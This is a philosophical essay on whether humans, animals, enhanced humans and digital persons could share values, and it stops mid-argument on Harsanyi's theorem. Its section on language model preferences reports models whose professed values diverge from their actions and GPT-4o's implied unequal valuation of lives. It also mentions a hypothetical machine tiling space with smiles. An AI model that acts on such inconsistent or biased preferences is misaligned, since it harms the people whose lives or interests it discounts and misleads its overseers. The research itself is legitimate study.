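# Can Very Different Minds Share Values? Value Pluralism in a Population of Varied Abilities and Kinds

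## What would it mean for very different minds to share values?

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and do not reduce to one. Liberty, justice, mercy and the relief of suffering are common candidates. The opposite view, monism, holds that there is one ultimate value, and that anything else worth having is part of it or a means to it. Nearly all of the debate has been about human beings, who feel hunger and pain in much the same way, can follow one another's reasons, are strong enough to hurt one another, and have one mind to each body.

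A varied population is one whose members differ widely in abilities, needs and what kind of being they are. Any human society that keeps animals is already a mild case. Stronger cases would include humans with greatly enhanced minds and digital persons, who are hypothetical persons realised in software. Could the members of such a population share values, and if not, what might take the place of shared values?

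Suppose four beings live in one town and share its laws and budget. The first is a human with ordinary abilities. The second is a dog, who feels pain, fear and attachment but cannot reason about rules. The third is a human with greatly enhanced reasoning, whose arguments the ordinary human often cannot check. The fourth is a digital person who can copy herself and can run a hundred times faster than a human brain. At that speed, she lives through about 33 days while the ordinary human sleeps for eight hours. If she and all her copies copy themselves once an hour, there are 256 of her by morning. Neither the enhanced human nor the digital person exists yet, and nobody knows whether software could have experiences. The example assumes that she does have them, because a program without experiences would raise a different and perhaps easier question.

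### Pluralism and its neighbours

Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997), an Oxford philosopher and historian of ideas, gave pluralism its best-known statement. In "On the Pursuit of the Ideal", an address that The New York Review of Books printed in 1988, he argued that values can conflict without either being false, and that a world in which all good things coexist is "conceptually incoherent", not merely out of reach. He had once shared what he described as the assumption of most Western thinkers since Socrates, that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers are compatible. Reading Machiavelli made him doubt that they were compatible. The civic virtues that made Rome strong cannot be combined in one state with the Christian virtues of humility and acceptance of suffering, and Machiavelli offered no higher standard for choosing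 between them. Berlin found the same kind of conflict within single societies and individuals, such as between strict justice and mercy, spontaneity and planning, or an artist's masterpiece and the happiness of the family who suffer while he produces it.

That is a strong claim, and Berlin did not rest pluralism on it alone. Joshua Cherniss and Henry Hardy point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* that he also appealed to ordinary experience of the choices people face. Which ground one prefers matters little for humans but a good deal for a varied population. The artist's dilemma arises largely because he has one body and a limited number of hours. A digital person could send one copy to the studio and keep another at home, which would make the conflict much milder for her, or perhaps remove it. Copying would not help a judge who must choose between justice and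 mercy, since nobody can both punish and pardon the same offender for the same act. So some of Berlin's conflicts seem to come from the values themselves and others from the bodies and lifespans of the beings who hold them, and human experience alone is a poor guide to which are which.

Pluralism is a claim about values, so it differs from moral disagreement, which is the fact that agents hold different moral views, whether or not several of those views are correct. The judge may face two values without disagreeing with anyone. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure counts, and a zealot, who thinks only obedience to God counts, are both monists, yet they disagree about almost everything. In one of Berlin's examples, one person always tells the truth and another thinks the truth is sometimes too painful and destructive. They disagree, but it takes a further argument to show that honesty and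 kindness are both basic and that neither person is simply mistaken.

Pluralism also differs from relativism. Berlin illustrated relativism with taste, where one person prefers coffee, another prefers champagne, and there is no more to say. He denied that values are like this, because a person with enough imagination can understand why others pursue ends that she does not. Cherniss and Hardy doubt that this marks the difference, and rightly, since a coffee drinker can easily understand a taste for champagne. The two views differ more clearly on whom a value binds. On one common definition, the relativist thinks that a value binds only those whose outlook includes it, a position that the political theorist Steven Lukes summed up as "Liberalism for the liberals, cannibalism for the cannibals". On this view, a cannibal who eats a traveller violates no value that applies to him, whereas a pluralist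 can say that he does. Elinor Mason's *Value Pluralism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats the number of basic values as a structural question that leaves open whether those values are objective.

Incomparability causes the most confusion. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, starts from items that "lack a common measure" and warns that philosophers have used the word "incommensurable" for a jumble of loosely related ideas. The strongest is that sometimes neither of two options is better, and they are not equally good either. For example, a woman must choose between a post as a nurse and a post as a cellist, and finds neither better. If the two were exactly equal, an extra five pounds a year for the nurse should make nursing the better choice. It does not, so on this argument the posts were never equal. Some philosophers reply that one post is better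 and she does not know which. Others reply that "better" is too vague a word to give an answer here.

A pluralist need not take a side on this. She can think that justice and mercy are separate values with no common unit, and still judge that mercy should win in the case of a starving thief. Berlin sometimes wrote as though a choice between ultimate values could only be arbitrary, yet his practical advice was to balance claims against one another and put the avoidance of extreme suffering first, which requires comparing them. The town's members can still argue about whether liberty or the avoidance of suffering should give way in a particular case if they cannot put the two on a single scale, but if they cannot compare them at all, they have no reason to offer whoever loses by the decision.

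### Three kinds of coherence

To say that a varied population has "coherent" values may mean one of three things. The first is consistency within each agent, which means that her values and judgements don't commit her both to doing something and to not doing it. A pluralist can be consistent as long as she settles her conflicts the same way in similar cases. The second is agreement across agents, which means that they hold the same values. The third is a shared framework, which is a set of values or rules that every member has reason to accept and that gives consistent answers about how to treat every member.

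Two minds can each have consistent values and still disagree. For example, an ordinary human might think only pleasure matters while an enhanced human thinks only knowledge does, without either ever contradicting themselves.

Suppose instead that the three who can speak all accept a code with two rules. Every person gets an equal share of the budget, and nobody may enlarge her own side's portion by her own choice. The code works well while there is only one digital person. When there are 256 of her, the first rule gives her copies 256 of the 258 shares, and the second forbids it. All three still accept the code, but the town has no shared framework, because the rules contradict each other about the copies. Each of the three had also held inconsistent rules without having had occasion to notice. If they drop the second rule, their shared code is consistent, but they still have no framework,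 because the code covers only persons and not the dog.

A framework can also exist without agreement, since having a reason to accept a rule is different from accepting it. Suppose the town's reservoir supplies drinking water to the humans and the dog and cools the digital person's hardware. All of them have reason to accept a rule against polluting it, even if the enhanced human mistakenly rejects the rule. Similarly, they could all have reason to accept a whole framework that some of them reject.

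Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, wrote that where people agree on ends "the only questions left are those of means", and he did not regard such questions as political. The case of the copies counts against this. Everyone in the town has accepted equal shares for persons as an end, but no engineer could work out how many shares the copies should get. Berlin might answer that people who disagree about the copies never fully agreed on the end. He may be right, but then nobody can tell whether a population agrees on its ends without first knowing who will be in it.

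The definition of a shared framework is hard to apply to the dog. Dogs neither accept nor reject rules, so it is unclear what it would mean for a dog to have reason to accept one. The most workable reading is that a rule passes if a guardian who considered only the dog's interests would have reason to accept it for him. One could object that this stretches the word "shared", and that the rules protect the dog without making him a party to them. On either reading, the rules must specify how to treat him.

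### The human horizon

Berlin (1998), in *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, an extract from his last essay, held that human nature limits what can be a value and that the number of human values is finite, "let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26". A person must be able to pursue a value while remaining recognisably human, and another person with enough imagination must be able to see the point of pursuing it. In the address in The New York Review of Books, he called this limit "the human horizon" and illustrated it with people who worship trees. An outsider can understand them if they think the trees are divine or symbols of fertility. If they worship wood only because it is wood, and give no other reason, Berlin does not know what they mean and says, "They are not human for me."

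He used the horizon to answer relativists, arguing that values are objective because it is an objective fact that people are people, and not dogs or cats, and that certain ends belong to human beings. He also used it to explain how modern readers can learn from Plato or from the novels of medieval Japan through the humanity they share with the writers.

Both uses depend on everyone concerned being human. If liberty is a real value because human beings are miserable without it, it takes a further argument to show that it is also a value for a being with a different nature. A digital person who felt no distress at confinement might have a different list of values. Berlin's position is opposed to relativism among humans, but when applied across kinds of being it starts to look like a relativism in which values vary by kind instead of by culture. Nothing he wrote excludes a large overlap between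 the values of different kinds. One might also hope for rational convergence, in which all agents who reasoned well enough would end with the same values, but the appeal to human nature provides no argument for it.

Mutual understanding is a bad guide to who deserves moral concern. Most people recognise a dog's fear at once, though the dog pursues no ideals and will never understand theirs. The enhanced human might understand everybody's values but have some ends that nobody else can make sense of, just as Berlin could not make sense of the wood-worshippers. That would not show that her ends are worthless, or that others owe her nothing. The same problem arises among actual humans. Cherniss and Hardy, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe Berlin as holding that all people can understand one another's moral views, except for those so far from normal perceptions and sentiments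 "as to be considered cognitively disabled, or really deranged", yet the people he excepts can suffer like anyone else.

Berlin was vague about how firm the horizon is. He distrusted the idea of a fixed human essence, and Cherniss and Hardy liken his view to the recognition of faces: human faces vary greatly and no formula separates them from non-human ones, but people can still tell the difference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Isaiah Berlin*, they say he probably traced our basic concepts mainly to culture, education, ordinary experience and social practice, and only a few to anything inbuilt. If values have similar origins, a digital person brought up among humans on human books could fall well inside the horizon, and the enhanced human could drift out of it over the years while keeping her human body.

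Another way to find common ground is to compare whole moralities and see what recurs. Michael Walzer (2019), in *Thick and Thin*, contrasts thick morality, the detailed, local kind that members of a society use among themselves, with thin morality, the universal minimum. According to Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin*, a review of the argument, the minimum includes objections to tyranny, brutality and the oppression of the poor, and Walzer describes it as "some reiterated features of particular thick or maximal moralities". Thin morality is therefore what local moralities repeat, not a separate foundation beneath them, so its content depends on which moralities are compared. If we added a community of digital persons whose customs grew up around copying and backups, an objection to brutality would presumably survive, but an objection to killing might need considerable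 rewording. The dog has no morality to compare, so he is included only through whatever concern for dogs recurs in the moralities of others.

### Four assumptions behind familiar moral thinking

Much everyday moral thinking, and a fair amount of moral theory, relies on four assumptions that people seldom state because they are roughly true of healthy adult humans.

People assume that others have needs and feelings like their own. The golden rule depends on this assumption, because it tells people to treat others as they themselves would want to be treated. A child who shares her chocolate with the dog is following the rule, but she may poison him. It is even harder to guess what the digital person needs. To a human, being switched off for a year seems close to death, but to the digital person it might be no more than missing a year.

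They also assume similar reasoning abilities. Consent, promises and blame all require someone who can understand what is at stake. Infants and people with advanced dementia cannot, so other people decide for them. If the enhanced human can explain her plans to the ordinary human only in simplified form, his consent to them begins to resemble a child's.

A further assumption is that the parties have roughly equal power. When each can help or harm the others, each has a selfish reason to keep the rules in addition to any moral one. Power is often unequal among humans too, and Berlin's remark that "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs" was about strong and weak people. It applies almost literally on a farm, where hens cannot punish the farmer for breaking faith with them. The digital person could have a similar advantage over everyone else in the town because of her speed and numbers,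 even if each step of her reasoning were ordinary.

Finally, people assume that persons can be counted. "One person, one vote" and equal shares of anything make sense only if it is settled how many persons there are. Humans are easy to count because there is one to a body and they never merge. Conjoined twins are a rare exception, but most people readily count them as two. Some animals are harder to count. If there are any interests in a beehive, it is not obvious whether they belong to the bees or to the colony. The digital person can change the number of persons herself, even overnight.

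Morality has long covered infants, people with dementia and dogs without collapsing, largely because people treat them as exceptions in the care of those for whom the assumptions do hold, such as parents, guardians, owners and voters. When this arrangement works, it is because the exceptional members are weaker than their guardians and no harder to count. The enhanced human and the digital person are exceptional too, but nobody in the town is in a position to act as their guardian.

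## Would all rational minds arrive at the same values?

Rational convergence is the claim that hard thinking alone would lead every reasoner to the values that everyone ought to hold. If it is true, nobody would need to act as guardian to the enhanced human or the digital person. Moral differences between kinds of mind would depend on how much time and effort each had spent reasoning, and the cleverest members of the town may well reach the answers first. If the claim is false, two of them could reason without error for a thousand years and still want incompatible things. The dog doesn't reason about values, so what matters for him is whether the values the others converged on would include any concern for dogs.

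### From valuing oneself to valuing everyone

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, gave the most ambitious argument for convergence in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). It starts from what it is to act for a reason. A dog that wants a biscuit goes and gets it, but a person can step back from her desire and ask whether it is a reason to act, and she needs an answer before she can act on it. Korsgaard thinks the person finds that answer in a practical identity, a description under which she values herself, such as mother, doctor or citizen. For example, a doctor gets up at three in the morning because a patient needs her and she is a doctor.

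Most such identities are optional. The doctor could resign, but she could not give up every identity, because then she would have no reasons at all. She needs some identity only because she is the kind of being who must have reasons in order to act, which is roughly what Korsgaard means by "humanity". So if she values any of her identities, she is committed to valuing her own humanity.

Korsgaard then extends this to everyone by arguing that reasons are public. Wittgenstein had argued that nobody could have a language that only they could understand, and Korsgaard thinks that, similarly, nobody could have reasons that have force only for them. Suppose a man is tormenting a stranger, and she asks how he would like it if someone did that to him. He can ignore her, but he cannot hear her words as mere noise. He knows that he would object and would expect his objection to count, so he has to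 admit that hers counts too.

If Korsgaard's argument works, it binds enhanced humans and digital people as firmly as anyone, since "humanity" in her sense doesn't require a human body. But the step to valuing one's own humanity is open to doubt. A patient values insulin only because she has diabetes, yet she doesn't value diabetes. Korsgaard can answer that humanity differs from an illness because the doctor makes her identity valuable by endorsing it, and she could hardly trust her endorsements if she thought herself worthless. That is a fair answer, but thinking oneself fit to choose is much weaker than thinking oneself an end that everybody must respect.

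The move from oneself to others is harder to defend. A chess player can understand why her opponent has reason to attack her queen without having any reason to help him. Reasons can therefore be public in the sense that anyone can understand them, even if not everyone who understands them must act on them. The comparison with language supports only this weaker sense of "public". G. A. Cohen, replying to Korsgaard in the same book, described a Mafioso whose code of honour gives him an identity as binding as the doctor's. Korsgaard accepted that the code obliges him in a way, but said that further reflection would lead him to give it up. Someone who doubts that rational minds converge on the same values would question that prediction.

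A dog cannot ask his tormentor anything, so in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) Korsgaard used a different argument to extend moral concern to animals. She argued that when a person treats her own hunger or pain as worth attending to, she values her good as an animal, not only as a reasoner, and consistency requires her to value the good of other animals as well. This argument still depends on the doubtful step from valuing one's own good to valuing the good of others. It may also not apply to a digital person who has never been hungry or in pain, because she would have no animal good of her own to value.

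### Parfit's hope

Derek Parfit (1942–2017), an Oxford philosopher, held in *On What Matters* (2011) that some things matter whatever anyone wants. For example, the nature of agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it. Instead of deriving morality from agency, he thought people could recognise such truths by careful reflection, somewhat as they recognise mathematical truths. Disagreement threatens this view because if equally careful people had deeply conflicting intuitions, none of them would have much reason to trust their own.

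Parfit therefore predicted that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they all knew the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, had thought through the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He admitted that this was partly an empirical prediction and could be wrong. His main evidence was an argument that the best versions of three rival theories would endorse the same principles, and he compared their supporters to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. The three theories were Kant's ethics, contractualism (which looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject) and rule consequentialism (which looks for the rules that would have the best results).

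It is hard to say which influences count as distorting. Suppose the digital person, after long reflection, still cares more about her copies than about anyone else. Parfit could call this a bias, but then the ideal conditions already include a good deal of impartiality, which makes agreement among those who meet them less surprising. The evidence from the three theories is also weaker than it looks. Susan Wolf, in a commentary printed with the book, argued that the theories capture different values, as a pluralist would expect. Even if the three do converge, humans produced all of them, so their agreement would be poor evidence about any other kind of mind, though decent evidence about humans.

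### Coherent minds with alien values

Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a preference can be consistent and still irrational. He imagined a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, but Parfit thought him plainly irrational.

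The American philosopher Sharon Street defended an imagined man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She suggested that readers find him irrational because they half imagine someone like themselves, whose other attitudes would make his choice a mistake. If they described him in enough detail for his attitudes to fit together, he would seem strange but not mistaken. She said the same of Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to torture people. In Street's view, an agent's reasons depend on what follows from that agent's own values together with the facts. So this Caligula has reason to torture people, though everyone else has excellent reason to stop him. She did not think such people were common, and the real Caligula presumably had some values that condemned what he did.

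Whether a coherent Caligula refutes rational convergence depends on what "reasoning well" means. If it means having true beliefs, making no logical errors and having attitudes that fit together, then one Caligula is enough to refute it, provided such a being is possible. If it also means responding correctly to the badness of pain, Caligula has reasoned badly and is no counterexample, but only because supporters of the claim have put the right answer into the definition. The claim then no longer assures the town of how a very clever newcomer will behave. Korsgaard tried to derive morality from the thinner definition alone, which would have avoided this problem if it had succeeded.

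In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a moral sense if its intellect developed far enough, but not necessarily the human one. If people were reared under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Such people could reason very well, and it is hard to see which of their premises would lead them to spare their brothers.

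One could reply that the bees share our basic values but live in different circumstances. If a hive would starve unless it killed its males, a human utilitarian might reluctantly recommend killing them. We could test this reply by giving the bees plenty of food. If they still thought it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, their values would differ from ours; otherwise, only their circumstances would. Darwin's remark is too brief to settle which he had in mind.

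"A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (Street, 2006) uses the same thought against realists, who think moral truths are independent of our attitudes. Natural selection shaped what humans care about, and it favoured care for children and gratitude for favours because these helped our ancestors to leave descendants. If moral truth played no part in this process, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values came close to it. Biologically, it is simpler to suppose that parents who cared for their children had more surviving children than to suppose, as a realist might, that our ancestors did well because they grasped the moral truth. The best response is probably that people can reason their way beyond what selection gave them, as they have in higher mathematics and as some have in coming to care about distant strangers. Street could answer that concern for strangers grew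 out of an evolved sympathy, which the bees might lack.

In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), the philosopher David Enoch argued against deriving morality from agency. He granted for the sake of argument that nobody counts as an agent without certain aims or commitments. He then imagined a "shmagent", who behaves much as agents do but lacks those aims or commitments. If someone tells her that she is not really an agent, she can reply that she is happy being a shmagent. Trying to checkmate is part of playing chess, but that gives nobody a reason to checkmate unless she has some reason to play. Defenders of the derivation, such as Luca Ferrero, answer that nobody can opt out of agency as they can opt out of chess, and that even asking whether to be an agent is an exercise of agency. Enoch replied that a person who cannot leave a game may still have no reason to win it.

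The point about opting out has some force for human beings, who never had the choice. But in a varied population, the designers of a mind in software might be able to build a shmagent, which would plan, bargain and copy itself without the commitments Korsgaard describes. Its neighbours would gain nothing by refusing to call it an agent.

### Truth without convergence

In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), Enoch defended the view that moral truths exist and are as independent of us as anything could be. He disagreed with Korsgaard about where morality comes from, and the two of them show that whether moral truths exist is a separate question from whether all minds would find them. There are infinitely many prime numbers, even though no dog will ever know it. Similarly, cruelty could be wrong even if Darwin's bees reasoned flawlessly and never noticed, perhaps because they lack the feelings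 through which humans notice such things.

Minds could also converge on the same values without there being moral truths independent of their reasoning. Korsgaard does not think there are such truths, but she expects all agents to reach the same conclusions. Minds of every kind might also come to favour keeping promises because those who break them lose their partners. Parfit connected convergence with moral truth when he said that deep disagreement under ideal conditions would undermine our claim to know moral truths, but those truths could still exist even if nobody were in a position to know them.

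The town's members need shared values more than they need moral truth. If cruelty is wrong but the enhanced human cannot see that it is, the dog is no safer. He might be no safer even if she could see it, since she might agree that cruelty is wrong and not care. Shared values would be guaranteed only if every mind found the moral truth and was moved by it, and Enoch's realism could be correct without either happening.

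### Values that depend on a form of life

Some philosophers have looked for a position between one morality for all minds and a separate one for each agent. Philippa Foot (1920–2010), in *Natural Goodness* (2001), argued that we judge a person good or bad in the same way that we judge a plant or an animal healthy or defective. An oak needs deep roots, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats the kill without joining the hunt is defective too. Humans cannot live well unless they can rely on one another's word, so there is something wrong with a person who breaks promises. These standards depend on how a kind of creature lives, not on what an individual wants. Foot could therefore find fault with Street's Caligula without showing that he contradicts himself.

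Foot's standards apply within a kind, but most of the town's difficulties arise between kinds. A wolf who hunts well is bad for the deer, and Foot offered no standard above both of them. She could say that kindness to animals is part of human goodness, which would protect the dog from ordinary humans. It is less clear whether this would protect him from the enhanced human, who may be an unusual human or the first member of a new kind. The digital person is a harder case because she belongs to no species. If she can redesign her own way of life, whatever she chooses would meet a standard based on how her kind lives.

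In *Natural Moralities* (2006), David Wong defended pluralistic relativism, the view that there is more than one true morality but many codes are false. He thinks humans developed morality to cooperate and to live worthwhile lives, and that human psychology limits which codes can serve these purposes. For example, he holds that every adequate morality must include some norm of reciprocity, because people are partly selfish but readily return favours. Human nature leaves other matters open, such as how far duties to family and community should outweigh individual rights. Someone who sees that reasonable, well-informed people rank these differently may lose confidence that her own ranking is the only correct one, a state Wong calls moral ambivalence.

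If each kind of mind lived alone, Wong's approach would suggest that more kinds mean a greater number of adequate moralities. Bees who loved the hive more than themselves, for example, could perhaps cooperate without any norm of reciprocity. But if the kinds share a town, each added kind makes a common morality harder to find, because it would have to suit every psychology there. A norm of returning favours helps sustain cooperation among humans but would do little to restrain a digital person who never needed a favour. Some code might still work, perhaps with different duties for different kinds, but Wong drew his limits on adequate moralities from human nature, so he gives no assurance that such a code exists. He does recommend accommodation, a willingness to stay on peaceful terms with people whose moral views one does not share. The town could use this value, though it would be harder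 to recommend to a member who did not need the others.

### Extrapolating what humans want

Coherent extrapolated volition also relies heavily on human nature. It is a proposal about what a superintelligent machine should do if its builders could give it any goal they liked. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that the machine should work out what humans would want under better conditions and act on that, because he did not trust programmers to write down the correct moral principles.

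Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is for box B. The machine would find everyone's volition by modelling how each person would change if they knew more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is, if they thought faster and so noticed better solutions, and if they were more like the people they wished they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the machine should not count killing Steve as something that Fred wants. It would also model people growing up further together and influencing one another as they learned, because nobody forms their values in isolation.

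The machine would then look for wishes on which these improved people agreed. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a weak and confused preference among 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and settled one among 10 per cent. A wish would get less weight if it was hard to predict, contradicted the person's other wishes, or was so far from her present views that she could not understand it. Forbidding things would take less agreement than bringing them about. If our remote future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons that nobody can now grasp, that would be a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not to fill the world with more. The improved population could also decide which desires should count, and could replace the whole scheme. Before he published the essay, Yudkowsky had come to think that the weighting rules might belong in a later version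 of the scheme instead of the starting one.

He had some reasons for expecting agreement. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes or hasty thinking, and the extrapolation would remove those errors. He also thought that goodwill adds up while hatred cancels out. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hated each other, so their wishes conflicted, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everybody well. But he allowed that humanity might not want anything coherent, in which case the machine should stop. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the proposal, is more confident. It says the machine should leave people alone where their wishes fail to cohere, as they might over pizza toppings. If wishes seemed to cohere nowhere, not even on staying alive, the designers should suspect that they had defined "volition" badly.

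None of this requires all rational minds to converge on the same values. Yudkowsky called our shared emotional psychology "an invisible background assumption in human interactions", and warned that a machine trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces. He was counting on convergence only among humans, and Arbital is cautious even about that, conceding that humans probably do not all have the same implicit moral questions in mind.

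So the result depends a good deal on whose volitions the machine extrapolates. Yudkowsky would start with living humans and let their improved selves decide whether to add chimpanzees in a later round. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, objects that this treats animals and digital minds as a men-only version would treat women. They would count only as far as the included humans cared about them, and factory farming suggests that this may not be far. He would include every sentient being from the start, though he accepts that other considerations might outweigh his reasons. A reply on Arbital is that few humans would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could supply their needs, so a small minority who felt strongly could prevent it. That may be right, but Moret has in mind a future with vast numbers of digital minds, and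 even a small chance that humans would neglect them is serious.

Widening the group might be fair, but it would make the procedure less likely to work. If a dog knew more and thought faster but remained recognisably a dog, the extra knowledge would change little about what he wanted. If he also acquired language and moral concepts, it is hard to see why the result should count as his wish. Yudkowsky had this worry about infants. A six-month-old has no desire to become an adult, so extrapolating her mind alone might produce a very strange super-infant. Agreement would also become rarer as the group's members had less psychology in common, since a hive-bee, for example, might wish everybody well and still want her brothers dead.

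A wider group is also more likely to include somebody spiteful. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted a warning from Thomas Cederborg about settling conflicts by bargaining when a randomly chosen member would decide everything if the parties failed to agree. Suppose one member in a hundred would choose hell for everyone else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. A 1 per cent chance of hell then cancels out a 99 per cent chance of heaven, so the spiteful member could demand almost anything in return for doing no harm.

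### Is convergence an optional assumption?

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) regard Yudkowsky's proposal as relying on an assumption common among people who work on AI safety. They call it the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would arrive at a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Mathematicians who replaced that axiom got other geometries that are consistent and better suited to curved surfaces. Leibo and colleagues suspect that one could likewise drop convergence and keep the rest of ethics and AI safety.

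Leibo and colleagues also doubt that all rational minds would arrive at the same values. Some disagreements persist however much education, information and time people have. Communities differ over what counts as a good argument, so more argument need not bring them together. And children learn rules without being able to tell which ones cooperation depends on and which are arbitrary. Leibo and colleagues therefore prefer to look for institutions that let people live together despite their disagreements.

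The comparison with geometry is suggestive, but mathematicians proved the parallel axiom independent of the others by constructing cases in which it fails and the others hold. Nobody has done the same for ethics, and whether a theory can do without convergence seems to depend on the theory. Parfit could not give up convergence without losing much of his confidence in moral intuition, while Street's theory is incompatible with it. The comparison is also not quite fair to Yudkowsky, who thought it unlikely that a grand unifying theory of morality existed and planned for the possibility that humans would not agree.

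The best defense of convergence is that history has never tested it. Educated people still have interests, loyalties and short lives, so their disagreements show little about what they would think under ideal conditions. In 1800, the dispute over slavery was old and looked permanent. Anyone who had concluded that it was a basic difference of values, to be managed rather than resolved, would have been wrong, and enslaved people would have suffered for the mistake. I find this persuasive as a warning against giving up on an argument too early.

 

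The same reply, however, leaves convergence without historical support. If past disagreement shows little about ideal conditions, so does past agreement, all of which comes from one species. Convergence is therefore an untested hypothesis, which is close to what Leibo and colleagues say. They allow that better information can resolve some disputes, but they go too far when they decline to assume convergence on any kind of question, including questions of fact. A vet's evidence about whether the dog is in pain ought to count with everyone in the town, whatever they think they owe the dog.

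### Do language models converge?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, make a limited experiment possible because they are not human, there are many of them, and researchers can give each one the same choices thousands of times. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 written outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two outcomes and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the order swapped to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

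They then tried to explain all of a model's choices by a single noisy ranking. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are equal, the probability is one half. If they differ by one and the variances add up to one, it is about 84 per cent. The better this formula predicts the choices, the more the model behaves as though it had one consistent set of preferences.

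The fit improved as models became larger. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, also became less frequent. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. The larger models' utilities also resembled one another more closely, which Mazeika and colleagues call utility convergence.

A model gives up nothing by stating a preference, and later work suggests that this matters. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models and found that the fitted rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing. But using those preferences to encourage better work had no reliable effect, according to the summary in Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*. The consistency may also depend on asking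 every question in the same form. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compared six models' numerical judgements across different types of query, and rejected the hypothesis that they reflected a single dollar valuation. Changing the type of query sometimes reversed which offer ranked higher. The study used fixed prompts in only three domains, so it shows that inconsistency occurs but not how widespread it is.

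Wang and colleagues made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, so that their answers had consequences. When models picked which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer cycles in their preferences (a correlation of −0.67). The evidence was weaker for choices between pieces of professional work. Some models tended to pick whichever option appeared in a particular position, and without the models that did this most, the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

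Agreement between models also varied with the task. Their rankings of question types were similar, with a typical correlation of about 0.79 between two models, but for sectors of professional work the correlation was only 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs hardly agreed at all. When the researchers invited the models to write about anything they liked, 336 of the 400 essays were contemplative in tone. But when the same models had a web browser and some free time, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

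Most of these choices have little to do with morality, and the results on moral dilemmas are mixed. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) gave four OpenAI models the trolley problem, in which one can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The models seemed to disagree until the author removed misleading features of the prompt, after which all four favoured saving the five. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) gave models from several companies 32 dilemmas that were more personal, ten times each, and found significant differences in how far they endorsed harming one person for the greater good. Wang and colleagues also cite Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that models profess nearly identical values but often don't act in line with them.

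Even perfect agreement among the models would be weak evidence that rational minds converge on the same values, because it could come from the models' similar training. They learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is the cause of their growing similarity, and companies then trained them in similar ways to be helpful assistants. Some of the shared tastes that Wang and colleagues found, such as an aversion to tedious work, are hard to explain by what the companies were training for. But the researchers had no access to the models from before the assistant training, so they could not tell where the tastes came from.

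Growing consistency in a model's values is not evidence of growing wisdom. From GPT-4o's choices, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, a ranking that nobody has defended as the outcome of ideal reflection. This result fits Street's view that almost any set of values can be made consistent. A better test would compare models trained on separate bodies of text, some containing no human moral argument, to see whether their values grew more alike as the models became more capable.

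## Can the interests of very different minds be compared and added up?

If the town's members cannot count on reasoning their way to the same values, they might still treat one another fairly by adding up everyone's interests as they are and choosing whatever gives the largest total. They would not have to agree about anything else. John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-born economist, gave the best-known argument for adding interests in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), deriving it from three assumptions that look modest.

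The assumptions concern prospects, which are options whose results may be uncertain, such as a bet or a new medicine. Harsanyi assumed that each individual ranks prospects as expected utility theory requires. One can then give each outcome a number, its utility for her, and she ranks prospects by their average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability. He assumed that the social ranking, which runs from worse to better overall, has the same structure. He also assumed that if every individual is indifferent between two prospects, they are equally good for society. It follows that the social utility W of an outcome x is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant, as in the version that Mongin (1994) gives:

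W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

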